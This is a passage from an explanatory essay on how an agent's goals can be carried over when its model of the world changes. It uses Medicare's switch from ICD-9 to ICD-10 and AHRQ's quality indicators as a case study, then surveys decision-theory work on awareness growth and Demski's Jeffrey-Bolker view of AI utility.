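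The United States had used the old codes, ICD-9-CM, since 1979. *Impact of the Transition to ICD-10 on Medicare Inpatient Hospital Payments* (Mills, Butler and colleagues, 2011) counts 14,025 diagnosis codes and 3,824 procedure codes in the old system. Its replacement, ICD-10, had 69,101 diagnosis codes and 71,957 procedure codes. Many of the new codes add details such as whether an injury is on the left or the right.

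Medicare pays hospitals according to the payment group each stay falls into, not the individual codes. Software called a grouper assigns the stay to one of several hundred groups, known as MS-DRGs, based on the codes on the patient's record, the patient's sex and how the stay ended. Each group has a weight, and the payment is roughly proportional to it. For example, a stay for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting blockage of the airways, had a weight of 0.7072 without complications and 0.9521 with one, so Medicare paid about 35% more when there was a complication.

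The codes are an ontology, and the grouper and its weights work like a utility function, except that they return prices. The old grouper could not read ICD-10 records, just as Dai's robot could not read a list of particles.

Most of the change was refinement. Four codes for Crohn's disease became 28, and each could inherit its parent's place in the payment rules. *Estimating the Impact of the Transition to ICD-10 on Medicare Inpatient Hospital* (2015), a presentation by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, puts about 130,000 of the 140,000 new codes in this class and describes them as no problem. It also calls it a myth that ICD-10 only adds detail. ICD-10 has no code for "malignant" hypertension, a distinction that doctors had largely stopped using. Many of its pregnancy codes cut across the old ones because they classify conditions by trimester, whereas ICD-9 classified them by whether the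 woman gave birth during the stay.

### Two ways to keep the old payments

CMS wanted each patient to end up in the same payment group as before. Its *Converting MS-DRGs 26.0 to ICD-10-CM and ICD-10-PCS* describes two ways to attempt this. One is to replace every ICD-9 code in the groups' definitions with its ICD-10 counterparts and leave the rest of the logic unchanged. The other is to keep the groups as they are, translate each incoming ICD-10 code into an ICD-9 code, and run the old software on the result.

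The second method has the form of de Blanc's U∘φ. The map φ translates a record from the new classification into the old one, and U is the old grouper with its weights. CMS chose the first method, but it had also published a map for the second, so Mills and colleagues could test both.

They started with almost 11 million Medicare records from 2009, all coded in ICD-9, and used the old grouper to find each patient's payment group. They then made an ICD-10 version of every record using the General Equivalence Mappings, an official dictionary that lists possible translations in both directions. They ran the new records through the rewritten groups, and separately mapped them back to ICD-9 and ran them through the old groups.

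Two later estimates covered only the rewritten groups. *Estimating the Impact of the Transition to ICD-10 on Medicare Inpatient Hospital*, by Mills, Butler and colleagues, used 2010 records, and CMS's 2015 presentation used 2013 records.

| Records | Method | Patients who changed group | Change in total payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Rewrite the groups | 1.68% | +0.05% |
| 2009 | Map new codes back | 3.66% | −0.34% |
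| 2010 | Rewrite the groups | About 1% | −0.04% |
| 2013 | Rewrite the groups | 1.07% | −0.04% |

On the 2009 records, mapping the new codes back to the old ones moved about 400,000 patients to different payment groups, and hospitals would have lost about $400 million. Rewriting the groups to use the new codes moved about 184,000 patients, and hospitals would have received about $60 million more. Every type of hospital in the study would have lost money under mapping back, between 0.14% and 0.46%.

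### Why mapping back did worse

Mills and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that a map translates each code the same way everywhere. Suppose a new code covers two old ones, and that heart patients with the new code would nearly always have had the first old code, while lung patients would nearly always have had the second. People who rewrite the groups can treat the new code as the first old code in the heart groups and as the second in the lung groups, whereas a map has to use the same old code for all patients.

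A map that translates codes one at a time also fails when the meaning depends on a combination of codes. ICD-9 had a single code for closing a stoma of the small intestine (a surgical opening through the abdominal wall). ICD-10 uses two, one for repairing the intestine and one for repairing the abdominal wall. Either code alone means a different operation in a different payment group. The team that rewrote the groups could program the software to look for the pair, but translating each code separately would produce a record of two operations that the surgeon did not perform.

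U∘φ could avoid this problem if φ mapped whole records to whole records, because it could then use the rest of a record to interpret each code. This would be closer to de Blanc's setup, where each state describes a whole world. Mills and colleagues did something like this when they made their ICD-10 records. The old code for implanting a radioactive element didn't specify where in the body it went, and the dictionary listed 263 possible sites. If the patient's main diagnosis was a disease of the prostate, they chose the prostate. But there are vastly more possible records than codes, so someone has to write rules for such a map instead of listing it record by record.

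The team that rewrote the groups also had the advantage of knowing which choices affected payment. One new code for pneumonia covers three old ones, but all three were on the same list of major complications, so the team had nothing to decide. De Blanc's algorithm doesn't use the utility function when searching for φ, so it can't skip ambiguities that make no difference to the goal.

The Medicare results suggest that when no exact map exists, the best φ depends on U as well as on the structure of the two models. CMS had chosen its map for Medicare's inpatient payments, deciding between alternatives by how often codes appeared in hospital records. When Mills and colleagues used the same map with another system of payment groups, which grades the severity of illness more finely, 4.90% of patients changed group. They concluded that no single map would suit every use without some loss of accuracy.

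### When one new code replaces two old ones

The team rewriting the groups still had to decide what to do when one new code covered two old ones that Medicare had treated differently. It usually followed the more common old code. Under ICD-9, "major depression, unspecified" counted as a complication and could raise the payment, while "depressive disorder, not elsewhere classified" did not. ICD-10 put both under one code. About 50 records in every thousand had the depressive disorder diagnosis and about 5 had the major depression diagnosis, so the new code does not count as a complication.

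De Blanc's map would have averaged the old payments. Suppose the complication had been worth an extra $1,100 to the hospital. Under the old rules, 5 of every 55 patients with the new code would have brought in the extra payment, for a total of $5,500. Averaging would add $100 to the payment for each of the 55, so the total would be right but every individual payment would be wrong. The team's rule pays the right amount for 50 patients and $1,100 too little for each of the other 5. An official who cares about Medicare's budget might prefer the average, but CMS's stated aim was to put each case in its old group, and only the team's rule does that for most patients.

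The team did not always follow the more frequent diagnosis. One new code covers both bleeding from the esophagus and a miscellaneous class of other esophageal diseases, which belonged to different payment groups. The 2007 records contained 10,167 cases of bleeding and 8,685 of the other diseases. The team still treated the new code like the miscellaneous class, because that was closer to the code's meaning and the lead for bleeding was not overwhelming. On those counts, the choice misplaced more old cases than the alternative would have. The official purpose does not specify how large a majority must be to outweigh meaning, so the team had to use its own judgment.

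### Who gains and who loses

The small changes in total payments are the net result of larger gains and losses. In CMS's estimate for the 2013 records, 0.41% of patients moved to a higher-paying group, which raised total payments by 0.13%, and 0.66% moved to a lower-paying one, which reduced them by 0.17%. The gains and losses together equal 0.30% of all payments, more than seven times the net change.

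For an individual stay, the difference could be large. Mills and colleagues follow 135,624 patients from 2010 whom the old rules had placed in the group for COPD with a complication. Nearly all stayed there, but 2,112 moved to the group without complications, where the weight is 26% lower, and 67 moved to a group with almost three times the weight. A hospital that treats many patients who move to the lower-weight group loses money, even if other hospitals gain.

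Most of the COPD patients who changed payment groups did so because ICD-9 had separate codes for flare-ups of two subtypes of the disease. A patient with both subtypes got two codes, and the second counted as a complication of the first. ICD-10 has one code for a flare-up of COPD, so the complication disappears, although the patient is just as ill. In the test, this counts as a departure from the old payment. But Medicare may have been overpaying under the old rules by counting one illness twice, in which case the new payment is closer to what it meant to pay. Measuring agreement with the old groups can't show whether the change is an error or a correction, because it treats any mistakes in the old groups as correct.

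Some patients moved because the order of their diagnoses changed. When a patient was hospitalized with anemia caused by cancer, ICD-9's rules usually put the anemia first, while ICD-10's rules put the cancer first, which generally brings a higher payment for the same treatment.

### Why a test was possible at all

Unlike Dai's robot, Medicare could still use its old standard. It had kept the old grouper and millions of old records that the grouper could process, so it could compare the old and new results for each patient. An AI system could make the same comparison if its designers kept the old model and utility function, along with many situations described in both ontologies.

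Medicare had no such store, so Mills and colleagues had to convert ICD-9 records to ICD-10. About 19% of the code translations were chosen at random, because the old records lacked the detail that the new codes required. This did no harm, since the rewritten groups ignored any detail that ICD-9 lacked. But because the records were converted from ICD-9, the test could show only whether old cases received their old payments. It could not include a case that the old codes could not describe, so an edge case like carbon-14 would never have come up.

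The results also depended heavily on how carefully the researchers translated the records. When they applied all their rules for reading a record as a whole, about 1% of patients in the 2010 data changed payment group. The share rose to 4.5% when they dropped several of these rules and translated codes one to one. With the crudest translation of the 2013 records, it was 6.5%, and eight payment groups lost all their patients.

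Another, less obvious weakness is that the same dictionary helped to produce both the rewritten groups and the test records, so some of its errors could cancel out. If it paired an old code with the wrong new one, the test record and the corresponding rewritten group would both contain the wrong code. The test would show a match, but a real hospital would use the correct code and might receive a different payment.

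A better test is to have people code the same patients twice from the original medical notes. CMS's presentation describes a pilot study that did this with 100 cases. Twenty seemed to change payment group. In nine of these, the ICD-10 coder had noticed something in the notes that the ICD-9 coder had missed, and in another nine the reverse happened. Only two changed because of the codes themselves. With so few cases, the true share of such changes could easily be anywhere from well under 1% to about 7%, so the pilot can't confirm the estimate of 1.07%. It does suggest that ordinary differences between coders affect payments more than the new classification does.

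### After October 2015

There seems to have been no official comparison of payments before and after the switch to ICD-10. Panacea Healthcare Solutions' *National CC/MCC Capture Rate & Case Mix Index Trend Study* (2019) reports that the average weight of a hospital stay rose 2.5% after the switch, from 1.58 to 1.62, far more than the predicted change of −0.04%. The study, by a company that serves hospitals, does not isolate the cause. Hospitals may have had sicker patients or documented complications more thoroughly. Mills and colleagues had also warned in 2011 that their estimate left out changes in how hospitals chose codes.

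There is better evidence on how many people the new codes placed in each disease category. CCW (2017), a white paper on Medicare's research database, the Chronic Condition Warehouse, compared 60 conditions in 2014 and 2015. Most stayed close to their earlier trends. But the share of patients with asthma rose from 5.35% to 8.72%, even though the new codes took effect only in October 2015. Doctors' claims for asthma had been steady at about 1.3 million a month and jumped to 5.1 million that October. Spinal cord injuries rose by 30% between the two years.

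The increase probably came from how the codes were translated, since millions of Americans are very unlikely to have developed asthma that month. ICD-9 had a code for chronic obstructive asthma, which ICD-10 includes in its codes for COPD. A definition of asthma that kept every successor of its old codes would therefore count people with COPD who had never had asthma. Each step in the translation would be defensible, but the resulting category would be wrong. Payments and research budgets tied to the number of asthma patients would have grown too.

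Broad categories hid such jumps, just as total payments had. *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems Across the Transition*, a study of 3.4 billion diagnoses of privately insured Americans, found no large changes in the 17 broadest chapters of the classification. *Impact of the ICD-10-CM/PCS Transition*, from the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, found that the rate of hospital readmission for any reason was stable for more than half of the payment categories, while the rate of readmission in the same category was stable for fewer than half.

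### Legacy and enhanced quality indicators

CMS had planned to copy the old payment groups first and improve them once it had enough records in the new codes. AHRQ faced a similar choice about its 101 quality indicators, which use hospital codes to measure outcomes such as how often patients break a hip after surgery, and it wrote two versions. AHRQ's *Review of Proposed Changes with ICD–10–CM/PCS Conversion of Quality Indicators* explains that the "legacy" specifications stay as close as possible to the old ones so that results can be compared over time. The "enhanced" specifications use the extra detail in ICD-10 to serve the original intent better, and are for judging current care.

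*Conversion of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's Quality Indicators* (Utter, Cox and colleagues, 2018) describes how the agency adapted its indicators to the new classification. The indicators are built from 212 sets of codes, each standing for a clinical concept such as "hip fracture". Software used the official dictionary to propose translations, which 77 clinicians and coding experts reviewed. They asked what each set was for, added codes the software had missed and removed ones that didn't belong. In the end, the two versions differed for 46 of the sets, which affected 67 of the 101 indicators, though most of the differences were small.

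The legacy version counts hospital stays for mild asthma and the enhanced version leaves them out, so the enhanced version is likely to give an appreciably lower rate of asthma stays. If a state switched from the legacy version to the enhanced one, its asthma care would immediately appear to improve. Someone who wants to know whether care is getting better therefore needs the legacy version, even if the enhanced one is a better measure of care in any given year.

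Keeping the old list of codes did not always preserve the old standard. The indicator for hip fractures after surgery had excluded fractures caused by diseased bone, which had their own codes in ICD-9. ICD-10 has codes that combine osteoporosis with a fracture, and its guidelines might lead coders to use them for patients who break a hip in the hospital. A faithful copy of the old list would miss those patients, although the indicator is meant to find them. AHRQ added the codes to the enhanced version, which in this case fits the indicator's purpose better, although the legacy version is closer to the old definition.

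The reviewers also postponed some proposals because they would have reopened decisions about what an indicator should measure. This kept translating a standard separate from revising it, a distinction that de Blanc's formula cannot represent. The reviewers could draw this distinction only because they knew why the indicators existed, and they still had to decide case by case whether a proposal translated the standard or revised it.

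Five sets of codes, used in 22 indicators, had no straightforward translation. One indicator counted reopened surgical wounds using a procedure code for closing them again. ICD-10's procedure codes record what a surgeon did but not why, so AHRQ identified these cases by requiring both a diagnosis of a reopened wound and an operation to close the abdomen.

No such repair was available for breech delivery, in which a baby is born feet or bottom first. Three indicators, two for cesarean births and one for vaginal births after an earlier cesarean, exclude breech deliveries, but ICD-10's procedure codes no longer identify them. ICD-10 still has a diagnosis for a baby lying in the breech position, but not every such baby is born that way. Excluding births with that diagnosis would leave out some that the old indicators counted, while dropping the exclusion would add births that they left out.

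## Decision theory for agents that discover new possibilities

The officials who rewrote Medicare's payment rules had both sets of codes and knew what the payments were for. An agent that makes a discovery on its own may have only its old preferences to start from. Decision theorists have asked what those preferences require of a rational agent after the discovery, and they have proved some of their answers.

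### Savage's small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage set out the standard theory in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In this theory, an act's consequence depends on the state of the world. Savage proved that an agent whose preferences among acts satisfy his axioms chooses as if it assigned a probability to every state and a utility to every consequence, then took the act with the highest expected utility.

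Taken literally, Savage's theory requires states so detailed that they settle everything the agent will ever care about. He called a world described in this much detail the grand world. Nobody can think in such detail, so people use a small world that leaves out most distinctions. In one example, a man chooses between a sedan and a convertible as if he knew how much he would enjoy each, although the convertible will be worth having only if he manages to take a long vacation somewhere warm. Savage wanted to know when a person's choice in a small world agrees with the choice they would make in a more detailed one.

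A coarse description and a detailed one can agree about every bet of one kind and disagree about another. For example, a man might always bet his neighbors a sack of coal on whether the harbor will freeze, and not mind which side he takes. The coarse description gives coal one fixed value, so it implies that he thinks the probability of a freeze is 1/2. In the detailed description, he thinks the probability is only 1/3, but coal is worth twice as much to him when the harbor freezes. A bet on a freeze is then worth 1/3 × 2 and a bet against it is worth 2/3 × 1, which is the same, so the two descriptions agree about every bet for coal. If the neighbors start betting biscuits, which are worth the same to him in any weather, the coarse description still implies that he doesn't mind which side he takes, but he prefers to bet against a freeze.

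Savage thought people were unlikely to be misled in this way, though he admitted he could not give a usable test for it. He was also considering someone who has detailed preferences and wants to know whether a coarse summary of them is safe, whereas an agent in an ontological crisis has only coarse preferences and needs detailed ones.

### Jeffrey's average and the split diamond

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey removed Savage's division between states and consequences in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), using mathematics developed by Ethan Bolker. In the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, probability and desirability both belong to propositions, such as "it freezes and I win coal". If A and B can't both be true, then

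des(A or B) = [P(A) × des(A) + P(B) × des(B)] ÷ [P(A) + P(B)]

The desirability of a proposition is the average of the desirabilities of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. The theory can handle the coal example because winning the coal in a freeze and winning it in mild weather are different propositions with different desirabilities. An agent that obeys the rule and has desirabilities at both levels of detail will get the same answer from either.

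The rule is less helpful to an agent that has only just learned to make a distinction. Suppose "carbon diamond" has a desirability of 10, and the agent then discovers that a diamond might be made of ordinary carbon, with a probability of 99%, or of carbon-14, with a probability of 1%. If "carbon diamond" keeps its desirability of 10, all of these assignments are coherent:

| Ordinary diamond | Carbon-14 diamond | Weighted average |
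|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.9 + 0.1 = 10 |
| 10.1 | 0.1 | 9.999 + 0.001 = 10 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 + 10 = 10 |

An agent with the first pair of values doesn't care which carbon isotope it uses, one with the second pair hardly wants carbon-14, and one with the third pair wants only carbon-14. The rule excludes some pairs, such as (10, 0), whose average is 9.9. But it gives one equation for two unknowns, so it limits the new values without determining them.

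The limit is also weakest for the rarer kind. Raising the value of an ordinary diamond by 0.1 allows the value of a carbon-14 diamond to fall by 9.9. Edge cases are usually things the agent considered improbable or never encountered, so its old values constrain them least. However, an agent that can manufacture diamonds can make the rare kind common.

Even this limit depends on keeping the old figure of 10. Jeffrey's rule doesn't require that, because it relates only desirabilities that an agent has at the same time. Keeping the figure can be a mistake, as it is for the child who picks mushrooms. Suppose she gave "mushrooms for dinner" a desirability of 10, then learns that one mushroom in ten is a death cap, with a desirability of −1,000. To keep the average at 10, she would have to raise the desirability of field mushrooms to about 122. It makes more sense to leave field mushrooms at 10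 and let the average fall to −91.

### How discoveries enlarge the state space

Savage took the states as given, so his theory doesn't cover an agent that thinks of a new one. The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, build the states out of acts and consequences instead. In their model, a state specifies what the consequence of every available act would be. For example, a traveler who can go by ferry or by bus, and who will arrive either on time or late, has four states to consider, because each journey could turn out either way. Three kinds of discovery can change them:

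| Discovery | Conceivable states | What happens to the original four |
|---|---|---|
| A consequence: she could be stranded overnight | 3² = 9 | They remain, and five others join them |
| An act: she could cycle | 2³ = 8 | Each splits in two, depending on how the ride would turn out |
| A link: the bus, which she thought was always on time, can be late | 2² = 4 | Two that she had considered impossible become possible |

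Karni and Vierø give historical examples of each. Columbus considered drowning, turning back and reaching India, but could not have listed a new continent among the consequences of his voyage. Nuclear fission was a new act with familiar consequences, since people already knew about electricity and explosions. As an example of a new link, they describe French doctors in Panama who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. The doctors did not know that mosquitoes, which bred in the water, spread yellow fever.

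In ordinary Bayesian learning, evidence rules out some states, and the remaining ones share out the lost probability in a way that keeps the ratios between them the same. Karni and Vierø's rule runs this process backwards, which is why they call it reverse Bayesianism. If s and s′ are old states, P is the old probability function and P′ the new one, then

P(s) ÷ P(s′) = P′(s) ÷ P′(s′)

Suppose the traveler's four states had probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If she now gives a total of 20% to the five states in which she could be stranded, the old ones fall to 32%, 24%, 16% and 8%. If she instead thinks of cycling, she divides each old state's whole probability between the two states that replace it.

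The second part of the rule is a substantive assumption. Karni and Vierø contrast it with a model by Ahn and Ergin (2010), in which the probability of an event can depend on how finely someone describes it. For example, a parent might estimate the risk of illness on a school trip at 10%, then estimate the risks of travel sickness, sunstroke and food poisoning at 5% each. In Ahn and Ergin's model, the parent's total can rise to 15%, while in Karni and Vierø's it has to stay at 10%.

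The theory doesn't determine how much probability the new states should get. Karni and Vierø answer that the usual Bayesian theory doesn't determine the starting probabilities either, and that in both cases an observer can infer them from a person's choices. That is a fair answer for economists, who study people already making choices, but it is less useful to an agent that has to work out what to choose.

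### Are the old values derived or assumed?

Karni and Vierø assume that a discovery does not change how an agent values old consequences. Their axiom of invariant risk preferences concerns lotteries, which are gambles with consequences as prizes. It requires the agent to rank two lotteries the same way before and after the discovery if both involve only consequences known before it. For example, if the traveler would rather arrive an hour late for certain than toss a coin between arriving on time and arriving three hours late, she must still prefer the certain delay after learning that she could be stranded overnight.

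The ranking of all such lotteries determines an agent's utilities up to the choice of a zero and a unit. So the part of Karni and Vierø's theorem on which the new utility function agrees with the old one on old consequences restates the axiom in numbers. The rule about probabilities is harder to prove and depends on further axioms, one of which requires that preferences between acts that differ only in the old states do not change. None of the axioms determines the utility of being stranded.

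Other work makes the same assumption. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) calls invariant risk preferences a key axiom and notes that research on games with unaware players assumes it implicitly.

The axiom is most plausible for consequences that the discovery doesn't affect, such as a late arrival. It is less plausible for the vegetarian who learned that her fruit jelly contains gelatin. She used to prefer jelly to cake and now prefers cake, which seems to violate the axiom. A defender could say that "jelly made with animal bone" is a new consequence, but then plain "jelly" may no longer be on her list, and the axiom doesn't apply to it. Someone therefore has to decide whether an old consequence is still on the list before using the axiom to preserve its value.

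When Wei Dai's coin-collecting robot switches to a particle physics model of the world, none of the old consequences remain on its list. Any new utility function then satisfies the axiom, including one that rewards the robot for emptying the jar.

The theory also doesn't cover the case where "diamond" splits into two kinds. A new act splits states, but utilities belong to consequences, and none of the three kinds of discovery splits a consequence. One could add "carbon-14 diamond" as a new consequence and use "diamond" only for the ordinary kind from then on. The axiom would then keep ordinary diamonds at their old value and leave the value of carbon-14 diamonds open, but only because someone had already decided that the old word meant the ordinary kind.

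### Can a new idea change the old odds?

Critics have mostly challenged the rule about probabilities, not the assumption about values. Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021) argues that the rule fails both when new possibilities join the old ones (expansion) and when old ones split (refinement).

In their example of expansion, someone sees their partner enter their best friend's house on an evening when the partner was supposed to be working late, and concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they might be planning a surprise party, which hadn't occurred to the person. An affair now seems less likely relative to an innocent friendship than it did before, although the person had already considered both.

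In their example of refinement, someone wonders whether the foreign-language film at the local cinema will be a thriller or a comedy, then realizes that the language might be easy or difficult. The cinema's owner is rather simple-minded, so this person expects easy language, which they associate with thrillers. To put numbers on this, suppose they first thought the two genres equally likely and now give easy language a probability of 80%. If 70% of films in easy language and 40% of those in difficult language are thrillers, the probability of a thriller rises from 50% to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 64%.

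A defender of the rule could reply that this person has only corrected a careless inference, since they knew about the owner all along. Steele and Stefánsson answer that nobody could draw the inference before thinking of the difficulty of the language, so the new idea was a necessary step in it. Another defense is that the person first thinks of the new possibility, with all the old ratios unchanged, and then learns something that changes the ratios. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing that happens at the second step could count as learning. They also reject the suggestion that "they are having an affair" expresses a different proposition once the party comes up, because the rule would have little content if any discovery could excuse a violation of it.

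They then test a weaker principle, Awareness Rigidity, which requires old probabilities to stay the same on the supposition that the truth lies among the possibilities the agent previously considered. In a pure refinement, the truth always lies among them, so the principle would keep thrillers at 50% and fails for the same reason as the stronger principle. They leave open whether it holds for expansions. They conclude that the old ratios should stay fixed when a new idea has no bearing on them, but that no general rule identifies those cases.

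The cinema example also shows that an agent's desirabilities can change while its values stay the same. If this person values a thriller at 10 and a comedy at 0, the desirability of going to the cinema rises from 5 to 6.4 by Jeffrey's rule. Someone who checked only whether each old proposition kept its desirability would wrongly conclude that the agent's goals had changed.

A further problem is that people may reveal a new possibility for their own benefit. If a builder tells a homeowner that there might be rock under her garden, she should ask why he mentioned it, and only then adjust her probabilities. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* deals with this by applying the ratio rule only to the possible costs of the other party that the newly informed person cannot rule out.

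Stefánsson writes in the abstract of a talk on joint work with Steele that rationality places few limits on how people respond to a discovery when it comes, but surprisingly strict limits on how they can expect to respond to discoveries they anticipate. The forum post *Open-minded updatelessness* applies the idea of growing awareness to a related problem in AI, where an advanced system might commit to a bargaining strategy before it has thought of a view of fairness that the other side holds. The system's aims in the bargain aren't in doubt, and the problem is whether it can escape a bad plan.

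### The singer in the shower

In *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (2021), the philosopher Anna Mahtani argues that no formal rule about old probabilities can be right, because two cases with the same form call for different answers. In one case, you are staying with Bob, a tenant who lives with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You give a probability of one half to the singer being Bob and one half to it being the landlord. Since Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, "a tenant is singing" also gets one half. Then you realize there might be another tenant.

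If all the old ratios stay fixed, the landlord must remain exactly as likely as Bob and as likely as a tenant. That leaves no probability for the other tenant. Intuitively, the landlord and Bob should remain equally likely but both become less likely than before, perhaps 40% each, with 20% for the other tenant. A tenant is then more likely to be singing than the landlord.

The second case concerns a fair ten-pence coin. You think the tails side always shows a lion, so heads, tails and "lion" each have a probability of one half. You then learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Treating this case like the first would give heads 40%, lion 40% and Stonehenge 20%, which makes tails 60% likely on a fair coin. Heads and tails should instead stay at 50% each, with Stonehenge's probability coming only from the lion's.

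Mahtani concludes that your old probabilities must leave out something that matters. She suggests that people have dispositional attitudes towards possibilities that have never crossed their minds. If the singer turned out to be another tenant, you would be mildly interested if this was your first visit to a large shared house, but astonished if you had often stayed in a small flat with two close friends. The difference in surprise suggests that you already had different attitudes to the possibility in the two cases. Ordinary Bayesian learning, starting from those attitudes, could sometimes explain your new probabilities.

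People may have dispositions about values too. The owner of the coin-collecting robot may never have thought about forgeries, but he would be annoyed to find a jar full of them. This gives a designer a reason to ask him about new cases. Mahtani's proposal doesn't help with every case, because she sets aside radically new concepts, and particle physics is radically new to the robot. Another limit is that a robot's dispositions come from its program. A disposition to fill the jar with forgeries would be the fault its owner is worried about, not a guide to the right goal.

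Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies to Mahtani by dividing the process into two stages. On this approach, the agent first revises its set of possibilities and then extends its beliefs to them. It must match each old proposition to a new one before it can apply a rule such as reverse Bayesianism. In the shower case, the old "a tenant is singing" corresponds to "Bob is singing", and in the coin case, the old "lion" corresponds to "tails". With these matches, the ratio rule gives the intuitive answer in both cases.

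The matches serve the same function as de Blanc's translation map, so a theory that started from beliefs needs such a map too. A match that is right for beliefs can still be wrong for a goal. Suppose you had decided to make breakfast for the tenant. You should cook for one if your reason was to thank Bob for having you to stay, but for two if it was that the landlord never lets his tenants use the stove. Your reason makes no difference to the probabilities in the shower case.

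In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson rejects the argument that orthodox Bayesianism needs to change, and holds that all awareness growth consists in drawing finer distinctions. Critics say this view requires a catch-all proposition such as "something I haven't thought of", and Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can make sense of one.

Catch-alls are useful in goals. The school canteen could tell its software never to give Tom any ingredient missing from its original list, which would have kept him safe from lupin flour. But he would also go without every harmless new ingredient until someone approved it, because a catch-all treats everything in it the same.

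### Losing an old concept

In the theories discussed so far, an agent can gain concepts but never lose them. Steele and Stefánsson define growing awareness as adding basic propositions to those the agent already has. Under that definition, a family that starts sorting its laundry by temperature would still have the old categories. It could combine the two systems into finer categories, such as "Anna's clothes that need 40 degrees", and each old category would be a union of these, so the family could still state the goal of getting Anna's clothes clean by Friday. A cross-cutting change causes trouble only when the agent gives up the old categories, and these models leave that case out.

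Schipper (2026), in *Awareness and AGM Belief Revision*, combines the study of awareness with AGM, the main formal theory of how people should revise their beliefs, which assumes a fixed vocabulary. His model contains many state spaces, some with richer vocabularies than others, and every state in a richer space has exactly one counterpart in each poorer one. When the agent becomes aware of something, it moves to a space that can express both its old concepts and the new one.

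Schipper also observes that reverse Bayesianism assumes an agent stays fully committed to its earlier beliefs, even after it finds that the set of states behind them was defective. He gives the example of an invented disease, cuppacupitis. Telling someone "you have cuppacupitis or you don't" gives them no information about their health, but it makes them aware of the disease. If they had been sure that a cold caused their symptoms because they knew of no other illness, they may now decide they were too hasty. Knowledge can survive such a discovery because it was true all along, but a mere belief might not.

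The same could be true of values. An agent that formed a preference by comparing two options may have reason to hold it less firmly after learning of a new consideration. Karni and Vierø's axiom doesn't allow for this. It requires the agent to keep its earlier preferences, whether it thought them through or formed them only because it was unaware of something relevant.

Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) come closest in this literature to elimination, by letting the discovery of new consequences reduce the probability of some old states to zero. A child who finds out about Father Christmas could move all her probability to states in which her parents fill the stocking. But she has only stopped expecting a visit from Father Christmas. She can still have preferences about the visit, and it keeps its old utility. As with the believer whose number of gods drops to zero, the goal stays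 well defined but may be useless, because for an agent that valued only such a visit, every act would now have the same expected utility.

Jeffrey's theory treats such a case differently. It leaves the desirability of a proposition undefined when the agent is sure the proposition is false, because the probabilities in the averaging formula then add up to zero. If an agent becomes certain there is no Father Christmas, the desirability of his visit becomes undefined.

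### Demski's utility without worlds

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), the AI safety researcher Abram Demski uses the Jeffrey-Bolker theory to question the usual picture of an AI's goals, which he calls reductive utility. This picture treats possible worlds as complete physical configurations of the universe and gives each one a utility that a computer could calculate to any precision. If an agent cared about beauty in a world of quarks, its utility function would have to include a beauty detector that works on quarks. Dai's robot crashed because nobody had written an equivalent detector for coins.

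Demski proposes starting from what the agent can think about. An agent infers both tables and quarks from its experience, so its beliefs and preferences can be about either. It needs probabilities and desirabilities for events, such as "there are nine coins in the jar", and these must obey Jeffrey's rule. It never has to evaluate a complete world, and there may not be any, because Jeffrey and Bolker's axioms allow every event to divide further.

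Demski's proposal would have prevented the robot's crash. If the robot values the event "nine coins in the jar", learning particle physics adds events it can reason about without removing that one. To plan, it needs to know how likely a given arrangement of particles is to include nine coins, which it can learn by examining jars. The robot can predict in terms of particles and judge in terms of coins because one set of probabilities covers both, whereas Feyerabend held that nobody can use old and new concepts in the same argument. The proposal is in effect a formal version of how Dai's physics students keep their everyday model.

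Demski also wants to allow goals that no computer can evaluate for a whole world. Suppose pressing a button on any day is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. A program that examines the days one by one would never finish checking a world in which nobody presses the button. But an agent can still assign a probability to the button ever being pressed, and lower it as days pass without a press. According to a review published with the post, this is not always possible, because if a randomly chosen computer program determines when to press the button, no computer can calculate the probability that it will ever be pressed.

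The same review calls the problem of ontology real but finds that Jeffrey's theory offers only "some hint of a solution at best". A full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent forms propositions and how it revises their desirabilities as it learns. It would also need proofs that the resulting agent behaves well. The reviewer adds that one can address the problem without giving up utility functions, and mentions infra-Bayesian physicalism, another mathematical framework that keeps them.

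Forgeries show what is still missing. The robot has to decide how likely it is that a perfect forgery is a coin, and it can't find out by examining the forgery. If it settles on a probability of one half and values coins in proportion to their number, it will treat two forgeries as worth one coin. This probability resembles the half value that de Blanc's map gave to the middle cell of the corridor, and it is a judgment about value, though it looks like a belief. If the robot instead counts both kinds as coins and values them separately, it has the split diamond problem, and many different answers are consistent with Jeffrey's rule.

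Demski would eventually replace Jeffrey's axioms with logical induction, a theory in which an agent may revise its expectations in any way that doesn't make it too easy to exploit through a series of bets. This condition also concerns only how the agent's expectations fit together, so it gives no reason to prefer any of the three pairs of diamond values over the others.

Demski's proposal also assumes that the event "nine coins in the jar" is still available to the agent after it learns physics. In Dai's example, the prankster's upgrade removed coins from the robot's model. Demski's robot would be safe from such an upgrade only if someone made sure that each new model could still represent coins.

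## Work that brought the philosophy to the AI problem

Demski built his proposal on the work of the philosopher Jeffrey and the mathematician Bolker. Other writers on ontological crises in AI seem to have drawn less on academic work, and least of all on research into conceptual change.

### Who cites whom

De Blanc ended his 2011 paper by saying that difficult philosophical problems remained and that he hoped other thinkers would consider them. The paper's only reference is to Hutter's work on AIXI, and it cites no philosophy of science or knowledge engineering that those thinkers could have built on. LessWrong's index page on ontological crises lists only de Blanc's paper under further reading.

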